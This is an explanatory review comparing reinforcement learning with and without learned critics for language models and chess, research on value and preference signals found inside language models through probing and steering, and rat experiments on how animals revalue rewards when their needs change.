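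The group average estimates the model's chance of solving the question, which is the value of the situation before the first token. With only eight answers, the estimate is rough. If the true chance is 0.25, all eight answers will be wrong about one time in ten. Every score is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO therefore removes the separate value component but still estimates a value, though only a "volatile" one in Fox and Loewenstein's sense. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites a mathematical analysis that reaches a similar conclusion.

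Shao and colleagues used GRPO with 64 answers per question on a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Its accuracy rose from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on MATH, which contains competition problems, and from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, which contains easier word problems. So a language model can learn from reward without a critic, though these figures don't show whether a critic would have helped. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source developers then largely abandoned critics because critics used extra memory, made training more complicated and gave poor value estimates.

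### Good and bad critics

The complaint about the critic's quality had some basis. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested how well PPO's critic judged the steps of a mathematical solution. They measured the true value of a step by having the model finish the solution from there 256 times, then checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the best of five possible next steps. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance.

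The same critics scored well on the usual measure, with estimates that accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the variation in results. Both findings can be true because a critic can predict results fairly well by recognising which questions are easy, even if it cannot distinguish good steps from bad ones.

Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced PPO's critic and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. At each step of a solution, their method has the model finish the solution nine times and takes the average reward as the value of that step. It beat both PPO and GRPO on MATH and GSM8K, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. The extra sampling made each round of training up to five times slower, but the smaller model reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time and the larger one in two-thirds of the time.

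This is good evidence that assigning credit to individual steps helps, and it shows that the credit needn't come from a learned function. But the method works only if the system can return to an intermediate point and try again. A language model can reread the first half of its answer and continue from there, whereas a robot can't return to the moment before it dropped a glass.

Better training can also repair the critic. In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, and tested it on the 2024 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. The scores without a critic come from earlier work on the same model.

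| Method | Critic? | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | Yes | 5 |
| GRPO | No | 47 |
| DAPO, a refinement of GRPO | No | 50 |
| VAPO without advance training of the critic | Yes | 11 |
| VAPO | Yes | 60 |

Plain PPO did badly because its critic started as a copy of a network that scores finished answers. Such a network tends to give unfinished answers low scores, and these errors accumulated over long solutions. The model stopped reasoning and gave short, direct answers. VAPO trains the critic on complete results before the policy starts to change.

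VAPO also changes how much the policy's training relies on the critic. PPO usually mixes real outcomes with the critic's estimates in a proportion set by a parameter called λ (lambda). At the common setting of 0.95, the final reward has a weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent, for a token 100 places before the end, and nearly all the rest comes from the critic's estimates. VAPO raises λ for longer answers so that the real outcome keeps some influence. Without this change, the score falls to 45.

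These results show that a bad critic can be much worse than none. They are weaker evidence that a good critic helps, because VAPO also includes changes unrelated to the critic. One of them, extra imitation of correct answers, accounts for six of the ten points by which VAPO beats DAPO.

### The same training with and without a critic

Wei and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. PPO and GRPO started from the same policy, used the same update rule, and differed mainly in how they scored actions. The researchers also varied the *batch size*, the number of attempts the system learns from in each update.

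They explain the results by how closely an update points in the direction that would increase reward fastest. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is 1 for a perfect update and 0 for a useless one. On average, it is roughly

c/√(1 + ν/B)

where B is the batch size. The *alignment* c is the cosine that the method would reach with unlimited attempts, and the *noise scale* ν (nu) measures how much its updates vary by chance. Larger batches reduce the effect of noise, but they can't raise the cosine above c.

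Suppose a method with a critic has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 100, while a method that uses group averages has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 1,000.

| Attempts per update | Cosine with a critic | Cosine with group averages |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 1,500 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The critic is the better choice when attempts are scarce, and its errors matter more as the number of attempts grows. In simulated control tasks, where Wei and colleagues could measure these quantities, the formula closely predicted the cosines. In HalfCheetah, a running robot task, GRPO always had the higher alignment, and PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons.

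The language models followed the same pattern. On mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points at batch sizes of 4 and 16. At 1,024 and 4,096, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO. In the longer task, a 4-billion-parameter model worked at a computer's command line for up to 64 turns and received a single reward at the end. PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, but at 2,048 the methods scored within 0.6 points of each other.

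The critic remained useful at larger batch sizes when tasks were longer. In Pendulum, which involves balancing a simulated rod, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic once batches reached 4 attempts for 5-step episodes, 256 for 25-step episodes and 65,536 for 200-step episodes. In HalfCheetah with 200-step episodes, a version of PPO that relied less on its critic still led at 65,536 attempts, the largest batch tested.

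Wei and colleagues also counted the computing used to train the critic. On the command-line task, one version of PPO matched GRPO with about a quarter of the computing, 91 hours on a high-end chip compared with 342. But at the largest batch size, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29 per cent less computing. Sutskever's remark that a system can do without a value function, "just more slowly", therefore holds for small training budgets but not for large ones.

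In a control experiment, Wei and colleagues separated two effects of the critic, steadying updates and assigning credit early. They ran PPO with λ set to 1, so the critic served only as a baseline and never replaced the real outcome. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores stayed within 0.004 of those from PPO that relied lightly on the critic's forecasts, so nearly all of the lightly used critic's benefit in these tasks came from steadying the updates. Relying more heavily on its forecasts helped in mathematics at small budgets but fell behind GRPO at batch sizes of 1,024 and above.

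The comparison favored critics, which had access to information hidden from the policy, such as the reference solution or the grading tests. The command-line results also come from one training run per setting, on a small model.

Critics have attracted new interest in 2026 because agents now work through long tasks in which each attempt is expensive. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GRPO, which has no critic, doesn't identify which steps of a long task mattered, but also that learned values are badly biased when rewards are rare. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that a critic's accuracy depends partly on the policy it helps to train. Its critic learned from the same kind of target as PPO's but predicted results better late in training, perhaps because adjusting the policy by whole turns makes outcomes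 easier to predict. This evidence is tentative because there was only one run per model size. Open-source training is still mostly done without critics, and Wei and colleagues recommend choosing the batch size and the reliance on a critic together, for each task and budget.

### Learning values or learning moves

All these language models choose their tokens without using the critic. Chess offers a better test of whether a system should use values to pick its actions. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained three networks of the same kind on positions from human games, using the chess engine Stockfish to supply the correct answers. One network learned the value of each legal move, another learned the value of each position, and the third learned only which move Stockfish ranked best. The position-value network evaluated the position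 after each legal move and chose the move that left its opponent worst off.

Elo is a rating scale on which a player rated 250 points above an opponent wins about four-fifths of the available game points. The ratings below are relative to the network that learned best moves.

| What the network learned | Puzzles solved | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
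| Value of each position | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

When all three networks learned from the same games, the one that predicts move values had a lead, much of which came from having more training examples. A position with 30 legal moves yields 30 examples of move values but only one best move. When each network had 40 million examples, the two value networks were about equally strong, and both were still far ahead of the network that predicts the best move.

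This doesn't show that a system plays better *because* it picks moves by value. A best-move example contains less information, since it doesn't show whether the second-best move was nearly as good or lost the game. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that a network trained on Stockfish's preferences among all the moves would largely close the gap, but they didn't test this.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) provides some support for this explanation. Its network learned both to value positions and to choose moves by a policy. The policy was learned from self-play games in which a search program had considered many moves, so the examples contained more than the best move. The network reached an Elo of 2347 and solved 93.5 per cent of puzzles when it chose by its policy. It reached 2385 and solved 97.6 per cent when it compared the values of the positions after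 each legal move, but this took about 20 times as much computing. Values therefore gave better choices, but the difference in playing strength was small. The policy may have benefited from sharing a network with the value estimates, so this isn't a test of a system that never learned values.

Choosing by value can also keep a system from finishing a won game. Ruoss and colleagues' network predicts the chance of winning, and in an overwhelmingly good position several moves have a chance close to 100 per cent. The network sometimes switched between winning plans without completing any of them, and drew or even lost. Its values were accurate, but they didn't distinguish a win in three moves from a win in five. The researchers had to let Stockfish choose the move in such positions.

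A newer chess system uses values for training and a policy for play. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, started from a network of the type that Monroe and Chalmers designed and had it play against itself. After each move, the prediction error in the value estimates serves as the score:

score = (1 − v′) − v

Here v is the player's expected result before the move, from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, and v′ is the opponent's expected result after it. If v is 0.6 and v′ is 0.5, the score is −0.1, so training discourages the move. The value estimates also determine how much the network explores, so it tries varied moves while the result is in doubt and plays its top-ranked move once the game is decided.

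After about 2,000 rounds of training, the network solved 94.9 per cent of puzzles, up from 93.9, and its playing strength held steady or rose slightly. It used value estimates in training but needs only its policy to choose a move in a match. The result shows that this arrangement works, but the researchers did not train a version without value estimates, so it is unclear whether the estimates were necessary.

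### Looking ahead

Search gives a larger gain than switching from policy to value. Ruoss and colleagues entered two well-known chess programs in a tournament, along with parts of those programs. The full programs ran 400 simulations per move, using the policy to select promising moves and the value function to judge the resulting positions.

| Program | Policy alone | Value alone | Both, with search |
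|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

This tournament included no version that searched without a value function, so the table can't show how much of the gain depends on it. A search that stops before the end of the game has to judge unfinished positions, but it can do so without a learned function. Early chess programs used formulas written by people, and a program can also play a position out to the end many times and count the wins. AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, combined such playouts with a learned value function. The learned function judges a position in one step, which leaves time to examine more positions.

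Training can also give a value function some of the benefit of search. *Stop Regressing* (2024) reports that a network with 270 million parameters matched AlphaZero with full search on chess puzzles, without searching during play. The network was trained on move values that Stockfish had produced by searching.

### Asking for a result

*Return-conditioned* models avoid a critic in a different way. The best-known, the Decision Transformer (2021), is trained on recorded episodes to predict each action from the situation and the total reward that followed. When a user specifies a high total, the model produces the kind of action that preceded such totals in the recordings.

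A model that chooses actions to match a target reward never estimates how much reward to expect from each action, so it can choose an option that did well only by luck. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 5, while another gives 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. Every recorded reward of 10 followed the second option, so a model given a target of 10 will choose it, even though its average reward is only 1. A value function would avoid this mistake because it averages over the failures as well. A user could also avoid it by setting the target to 5, but they would have to know that 5 is the best reliable result.

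### Where removal costs something

None of these experiments shows that a *learned* value function is necessary for any of the four uses. The evidence that it makes learning more efficient is strongest for steadying updates. That benefit is large when attempts are few or tasks are long, and it can disappear when the system can make thousands of attempts per update.

For assigning credit early, the evidence for estimating the value of individual steps is stronger than the evidence for learning a function to supply those estimates. Search has to judge unfinished positions, and a learned function can do this efficiently. A trained policy can pick actions well without values. Comparing values made the chess programs somewhat stronger but took much more computation per move.

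However, GRPO estimates the expected reward by averaging over a group of attempts at the same question, so a system that meets each situation only once can't use it. Without a critic, such a system can still use a running average of past rewards as its baseline, but that average doesn't distinguish a poor attempt at an easy task from a good attempt at a hard one. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* cites evidence that group averages are generally a poor substitute for a critic in reinforcement learning outside language models. The success of critic-free training therefore depends partly on how easily a language model can try the same question again.

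## Value signals found inside language models

A finished language model outputs only a probability for each possible next token, whether or not developers trained it with a critic. Training might still lead the model to represent how well it is doing, or how good an option is, in its internal activity. The theoretical link between an ideal policy and its values is a reason to look for such representations, but researchers have to examine that activity to find out whether they exist.

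At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers. Each position in the list is a *unit*, which some researchers call a neuron. A *direction* is a pattern across all the units, such as "unit 1 slightly up, unit 2 well down", and each token's list contains more or less of that pattern.

Researchers can test a suspected value signal in three ways:

- *Probing* can show that the activity contains information about value, but not that the model uses it.
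- *Ablation* means removing some of the activity, for instance by setting units to zero. If behaviour changes, the model was using that activity, but perhaps for something other than value.
- *Steering* means adding or subtracting a direction. If adding it to an option makes the model choose that option more often, and subtracting it does the opposite, general damage can't explain the result.

These tests usually give increasingly strong evidence that a signal can affect choice. But successful steering doesn't show that the model needs the signal, and ablation is the better test of that.

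### The chance of success

Xu and colleagues looked for an estimate of V, defined here as the chance that a model will answer a question correctly. They used temporal-difference learning to train a probe on one layer at a time, and tested its forecasts before the model began its answer. Then they removed units from the probe's input, starting with those it gave the least weight. The forecasts hardly got worse, even with under 1 per cent of the units left. They call the remaining units *value neurons*.

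The forecasts were only moderately accurate. In pairs of one question the model went on to answer correctly and one it got wrong, the probe gave the correctly answered question the higher value 67 per cent of the time, averaged over four models and two tests. Using question length alone gave 62 per cent, and for one model this beat the probe on both tests. The probe may therefore have worked partly by detecting hard questions, a weakness that Kazemnejad and colleagues also found in critics. Forecasts made at the end of the answer were better, mostly above 80 per cent.

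Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to create these units from nothing. Xu and colleagues compared a model that had not undergone reinforcement learning with two models that other developers had trained from it. Of the units in the original model's top 1 per cent, about 45 per cent were also in the top 1 per cent of each descendant, compared with the 1 per cent expected by chance.

They also looked for prediction errors. At the end of each paragraph of a solution, they had the model finish the solution several times to estimate its chance of success, and they used the change in that estimate from one paragraph to the next as the error. A small set of units, which they call *dopamine neurons*, predicted these errors about as well as a whole layer did. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the correlation averaged only 0.28 across layers, counting only large changes. But when a program used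 the probe to pick the best of four possible next steps, three models averaged 72.3 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 66.1 per cent when it picked at random. The signal is informative, but this experiment doesn't show that a model uses it without the program.

To test whether models use the value units, Xu and colleagues set the top 1 per cent in a single layer to zero. Before this change, the model's accuracy on the mathematics test was 75.2 per cent.

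| Layer | Accuracy without value units | Accuracy without random units |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% |

Silencing the value units in layer 2 hardly affected factual recall. Accuracy rose from 42.6 to 46.2 per cent on one test and fell from 27.2 to 24.2 per cent on another. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the units are specifically related to reward.

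The length of the answers could also explain the difference. Suppose that silencing the units makes the model write one fatally wrong token in every 200. A 300-token solution would then avoid such an error only 22 per cent of the time, but a three-token name would avoid one more than 98 per cent of the time. A fall to 1.2 per cent is also larger than one would expect if the model had lost only an estimate of its chances, so the units probably do something else that the model needs to write a solution.

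Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and warn that the value units may overlap with units whose activity is unusually large. In layer 2, they removed four other sets of units or weights known for outsized activity or influence, and accuracy fell by at most 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value units. This makes overlap a less likely explanation for the drop in layer 2, but they did not report the same checks for layer 5, where the drop was largest.

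### Learning from rewards in the prompt

An earlier study linked prediction errors more directly to choosing. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, described a simple game to Llama 3 70B, a model trained to predict text. The model had to go left or right twice, and only the second move earned points. Over 30 rounds it often found the best moves. Q-learning predicted its choices better than a learner that considered only immediate rewards, and much better than one that repeated earlier moves. The model's weights didn't change during the game, so it could learn only by processing the text of earlier rounds.

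The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks activity down into many features, few of them active at once. One feature's activity had a correlation of 0.58 with the prediction error of a Q-learner. When they silenced this feature, the model earned fewer points and behaved less like a Q-learner. When they reversed and amplified it, features in later layers matched the learner's action values less closely.

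This is better evidence that the model uses a value-related signal than a general collapse in accuracy would be, because the change affected the kind of learning that prediction errors should support. The control was weak, though. Demircan and colleagues compared this feature with the one least correlated with the error. That feature may have been less active, in which case removing it would have had little effect anyway.

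### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

How much a model favours a task can differ from its chance of succeeding at it. For example, a model might be almost certain to add two numbers correctly but choose to write a story when offered both tasks. Researchers need to measure what a model prefers before they can look inside it for a signal of how much it favours each task.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They used 500 outcomes and put each question in both orders. They then assumed that the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, with a spread σ, and that the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at the time. This gives

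P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both σ² are 0.5, the model should pick x 84 per cent of the time. If both σ² are 2, it should do so only 69 per cent of the time. A computer searches for the averages and spreads that best fit all the answers.

The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes, compared with 25 per cent for random answers. Linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activity of a model's units, could also predict the fitted utilities. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

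Combining the two orders can hide unstable answers. A model that always answers "A" will pick each outcome half the time, so the method will record perfect indifference. This can't explain the largest models' results, because their preferences were also more decisive.

Other researchers doubt that such preferences are stable. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 warning by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell that question format strongly affects what researchers measure. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) cites work by Mikaelson and colleagues, who found some graded preferences about AI-specific outcomes, though these preferences were often incoherent.

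Gilg and colleagues used the same fitting method but asked models which of two tasks to carry out, so each choice had a consequence. They removed each of their five sources of tasks in turn and refitted the utilities, which had correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 with the originals. The results therefore don't depend much on which tasks were included, but this doesn't test whether they depend on the wording of the questions. Adding "You are a helpful assistant" to the prompt also made little difference (r = 0.975). But when the model was told to play an evil character, its preferences had a slightly negative correlation with the originals, so a set of fitted utilities describes a model in a particular role.

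### A direction that tracks what a model favours

Gilg and colleagues investigated whether models have an *evaluative representation*, which they define as a representation of how favourable something is to the model in its current context. Calling an ice cream good evaluates it, whereas calling it cold only describes it. They looked for a direction that predicts the model's preferences, changes when those preferences change, and affects the model's choices.

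A linear probe trained on a model's activity at the end of each task description predicted the model's fitted utilities for new tasks. The correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. On topics left out of the probe's training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A probe trained on the output of a separate text-analysis model did worse, which suggests that the content of the tasks doesn't account for all of the result.

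Stronger evidence comes from changing the model's preferences while keeping the task the same. When the prompt included "You adore cheese", the probe gave tasks about cheese higher scores, and the changes in its scores correlated closely with the changes in the model's choices (r about 0.95). In another test, the researchers changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography that the model had to adopt, for example to say that the character loved talks about AI. In 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma, the matching task's score changed the most of the 50 tasks. This meets the standard set earlier for a readable value signal, because the scores respond when a task becomes more attractive for a new reason.

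Changing the model's role could also reverse the gap in scores between harmful and harmless tasks. Harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones on the same topics when Gemma was in its usual role, but 1.15 higher when it played the evil character. The probe built on the separate text-analysis model still gave the harmful tasks lower scores. In Qwen, the gap shrank but did not reverse.

The researchers then steered Gemma as it read a pair of tasks, adding the direction to the words of one task and subtracting it from the words of the other. Gemma chose the first task about 1 per cent or 99 per cent of the time, depending on which task's words it was added to. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The original direction also steered Gemma's choices when it played other characters, and could make the evil character choose a harmless task.

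At full strength, the added pattern was 6 per cent as large as the layer's overall activity. If that activity were spread evenly over Gemma's 5,376 units, a typical direction would account for only about 1.4 per cent, so the steering may have pushed the signal well beyond its normal range. Like very strong dopamine stimulation in mice, such an experiment shows what effects a signal can have, but not how large those effects usually are.

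When Gilg and colleagues instead ablated the direction, removing it completely, Gemma still made the same choice in 98 to 99 per cent of pairs. They suggest that many other directions also contribute to the choice. For example, if 50 signals each added one point in favour of a task, removing one would leave a lead of 49 and the choice would stay the same, but forcing that signal down to −60 would reverse it.

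The paper also considers whether one direction is too small a part of the activity for its removal to matter. This explanation fits poorly with the control test, in which removing a random direction changed up to a quarter of the choices. A random direction includes a little of every unit, so removing it might disturb a few very active units that matter for other reasons.

The probe predicted preferences better in Qwen than in Gemma, but steering had much less effect. It changed the probability of choosing a task by about 6 percentage points in Qwen, compared with 94 in Gemma under matching conditions. Researchers could therefore read the signal in Qwen but could not show that the model used it. The trial was small, with ten pairs of tasks, and altering several layers might work where altering one did not.

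### Feeling-like states that change a later choice

Berg and Kaiser started from emotion instead of preference. They collected short passages about states such as contentment, relief, frustration and dread. Their direction was the difference in a model's activity between the pleasant and unpleasant passages. They wanted to know whether a state induced this way would affect a later choice, even if nothing in the text revealed it.

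Researchers had an unsteered language model describe two imaginary places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each. They then ran the finished text through the model again, steering it only during the passages about one zone, and turned the steering off before asking where it would like to continue. The words were the same in every condition, so the steering could affect the answer only through the model's stored internal results from the earlier text.

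In five of seven models, pleasant steering made the model favour the zone, unpleasant steering made it favour the other zone, and stronger steering had a larger effect. When the question was which zone to avoid, the effect reversed. A signal that only made one name more prominent would have favoured the same name in both cases. Steering along directions for unrelated contrasts, such as indoors versus outdoors, had smaller effects.

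This resembles Damasio's idea that a good or bad state becomes attached to an option and later influences the choice, except that the state didn't have to belong to the chooser. When the text described visits by someone called Maya, steering those passages changed the model's own choice about as much as steering passages about the chooser's visits, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08 in three models. Steering the Maya passages also changed the model's predictions about a third person who had visited neither zone. The induced state seems to work like a learned value of the place, and the model needn't represent it as its own feeling.

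The developers of OLMo-2-32B released versions of the model from several stages of training. The effect was almost absent after training on text alone and appeared mainly during *direct preference optimisation*, which makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. The emotional direction existed before this stage and hardly changed during it, so the stage seems to have taught the model to use an existing representation when choosing.

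This is limited evidence about ordinary choices, because the researchers added the signal themselves and the zones differed in almost nothing else, so even a weak signal could decide the choice. In a separate test, OLMo-2-32B used a tool to remove strong unpleasant steering on about 35 per cent of turns, compared with about 7 per cent for steering in random directions. But it could read the gloomy text it had just written, so it may have been reacting to that instead of the steering itself.

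Names for such directions can also mislead. *The Pain Axis* describes a test in which models were given extra training to stop them denying that they feel pain, then steered along a "pain" direction and allowed to press a button for relief. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports that strong steering along a pain direction made a model use words such as "guilty" and "worthless" in all ten of its completions. None of the 160 completions across all directions and strengths tested mentioned physical pain. The pain direction in that paper may have more to do with harsh self-judgement than with pain.

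### Why a direction need not be a component

The evidence supports different meanings of "having a value component" for different signals.

| Signal | What it tracks | Meaning supported |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted utilities | Which outcomes a model favours | As-if value, with probes that suggest a readable signal |
| Value units | The chance of a correct answer | Readable signal; the silencing results are ambiguous |
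| Error feature in the game | Better or worse results than expected | Causal signal for learning within a prompt |
| Preference direction in Gemma | Which tasks the model favours | Causal signal |
| Preference direction in Qwen | Which tasks the model favours | Readable signal |
| Induced pleasant or unpleasant state | How good a place seems | Causal signal, once researchers have created it |

None of these value signals is a separate value component, because the units that make up a direction also take part in many other patterns. Gemma's preference direction evidently does more than rank tasks, since it also distinguishes true statements from false ones, and steering along it changes the model's tone and attitude in open-ended conversation.

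The direction may not represent the same thing after further training. Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to behave like a sadist, and the probe built for the original model barely predicted the new preferences (r = −0.10). A dedicated value module could remain intact after such training and give high scores to different options, although training could also restructure the module.

A further experiment on Gemma found the closest thing to a two-stage design, in which the model seems to evaluate the tasks first and store its choice later. Steering the model's activity at the words of the tasks works best in layers 17 to 26. In layers 28 to 34, the researchers could usually reverse a choice by copying in activity from the end of a prompt that listed the same two tasks in the opposite order. When they copied activity from every layer into a prompt with two unrelated tasks, the choice reversed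 only 31 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the original tasks. The copied activity therefore seems to record both the position of the chosen task and which task it was. A separate value component would pass on a score for each task, and no one has yet shown that the later layers rely on such scores.

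## How valuation in animals differs from valuation in machines

Adding "You adore cheese" to a prompt immediately made a language model favour tasks about cheese. An animal's preferences can change just as quickly, but usually because its body has changed. Food is worth more to a hungry rat than to a full one, whatever the rat has learned about food.

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, point out that ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a designer sets the rewards, doesn't explain why an animal finds some things rewarding and not others.

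| | Animals | Most trained AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Where reward comes from | What an outcome does for the body | A score that a designer chose |
| Whether worth changes with need | Yes, sometimes at once | Only if the designer provides for it |
| How many needs compete | Many, such as food, water, salt and warmth | Usually one score, which may combine several goals |
| Whether value is stored or computed on the spot | Both | Either, depending on the design |
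| What is at stake | Survival | Usually nothing for the system itself |

### When a reward goes bad

Outcome devaluation, the test that patients with ventromedial damage failed, comes from research on rats. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then gave the rats more pellets and made them ill with injections. For some rats the illness followed the pellets, and for others the two came at separate times. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) report in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* that the first group later pressed the lever less than the second.

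The rats received no pellets during this final test, so they couldn't have learned from it that pressing now led to a bad outcome. They must have combined two things they had learned separately: that pressing the lever brings pellets and that the pellets are bad. A Q-learning system doesn't store what pressing leads to, so it would have pressed equally often in both groups.

Rats don't always combine what they have learned about an action with what they have learned about its reward. In experiments by Balleine and Dickinson, rats pressed a lever for sugar water in a single session and then became ill. They later pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar water again before the test and found that they now disliked it. Robert Rescorla, however, found that rats could adjust without a second taste.

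Balleine and colleagues think the difference depends on how close an action is to the reward. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. Half became ill straight afterwards and half six hours later, too late for them to connect the illness with the sugar water. The next day, the rats that had become ill straight away performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, a second taste of the sugar water reduced the first action too. So part of a rat's behaviour seems to depend on a value that it has to learn by experience, even when it knows what each action leads to.

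With enough practice, rats may keep working for a reward even after it becomes unpleasant. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025), Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues gave rats two levers, one for pellets and one for sugar water, then made one of the rewards unpleasant. Rats that could earn a reward about every 90 seconds pressed less for the unpleasant one, but rats that could earn one about every 15 seconds did not. The rats rewarded more often had also received about three times as many rewards, so the researchers repeated the experiment with the totals swapped, and both groups pressed less for the unpleasant reward. The habit therefore appeared only when rewards had been both frequent and numerous.

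### A repulsive cue that became attractive

In these experiments, something good became bad. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested whether something bad could become good, using a need their rats had never experienced.

In one experiment, a metal lever slid into a rat's cage with a sound, and then a tube squirted water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever came before a squirt of sugar water, and a third was followed by neither. Pressing the levers did not change what the rats received. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

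After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe shortage of salt. The next day they showed the rats the levers again, without any squirts. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so the drugs had not just made them more active or more interested in levers in general.

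Several days later, when the rats' salt levels had recovered, the lever became partly repulsive again. They had not tasted the concentrated salt water since the day of the test.

A stored value can't explain the rat's first approach to the lever. Suppose each squirt of salt brings a reward of −1 and the learning rate is 0.1. After long training, the lever's value is close to −1. The salt shortage would make the next squirt worth +1, but the rat hasn't tasted it yet, so the stored value is still close to −1 and the rat should retreat. Showing the lever without salt moves the value towards 0 but never past it, reaching about −0.35 after ten presentations. If salt were delivered instead, the value would take seven squirts to become positive.

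The experiment tested attraction to a cue, though, not the choice of an action for its results. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that rats in other studies often failed to perform a learned action for salt until they had tasted salt in the new state. Attraction to a cue doesn't always change with need either. In *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, rats learned to expect sugar after a cue, and researchers then paired the sugar with illness. The rats that tended to approach the cue itself kept doing so, while those that went to where the sugar arrived did not.

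### How a system can respond to a new need

A *model-based* system can rescore its options when needs change, as the driver with an almost empty tank has to. It stores the fact that the lever leads to a very salty taste, and works out the value of that taste when needed. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) argues that the rats did something of this kind. But it adds that a model-based system would also have failed if it had relied on remembered values, because the rats had only ever found this taste disgusting. Something in the rat has to turn a shortage of salt into a positive value for saltiness, even though the rat has never tasted salt while short of it.

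Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, show that a system can do this without a model of what leads to what. Their system uses temporal-difference learning to estimate a separate value for each kind of reward, then adds these values up, weighted by current needs:

V(s) = w₁V₁(s) + w₂V₂(s) + …

Suppose V₁ is the expected amount of salt and V₂ the expected amount of sugar. The salt lever predicts one unit of salt and the sugar lever one unit of sugar.

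| State of the body | Weight on salt | Weight on sugar | Value of salt lever | Value of sugar lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough salt | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Short of salt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The learned forecasts are the same in both rows, and only one weight has changed. The method also needs little memory. In a simulated room with 36 squares and three kinds of reward, it stored 108 numbers, while another method that records how often each square leads to every other stored 1,296. However, evolution or an engineer has to fix in advance which kinds of reward to track. Millidge and colleagues assume that rats are born with a separate record for salt.

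Adding the body's salt level to the inputs of an ordinary Q-learning network would not be enough, because the network would learn reliable values only for the salt levels in its training data, and these rats had never been short of salt. A language model can respond to "You adore cheese" the first time it processes the sentence, presumably because its training text describes many people with different tastes.

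Some evidence suggests that dopamine signals also depend on current needs. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) found that a cue for food triggered less dopamine release as soon as rats had eaten their fill, with no new pairing of the cue and the food. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons in a monkey and found that some responded more to cues for banana and others more to cues for juice. We would expect this if there were separate forecasts for each reward, but data from one monkey are very little evidence.

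### Wanting and liking

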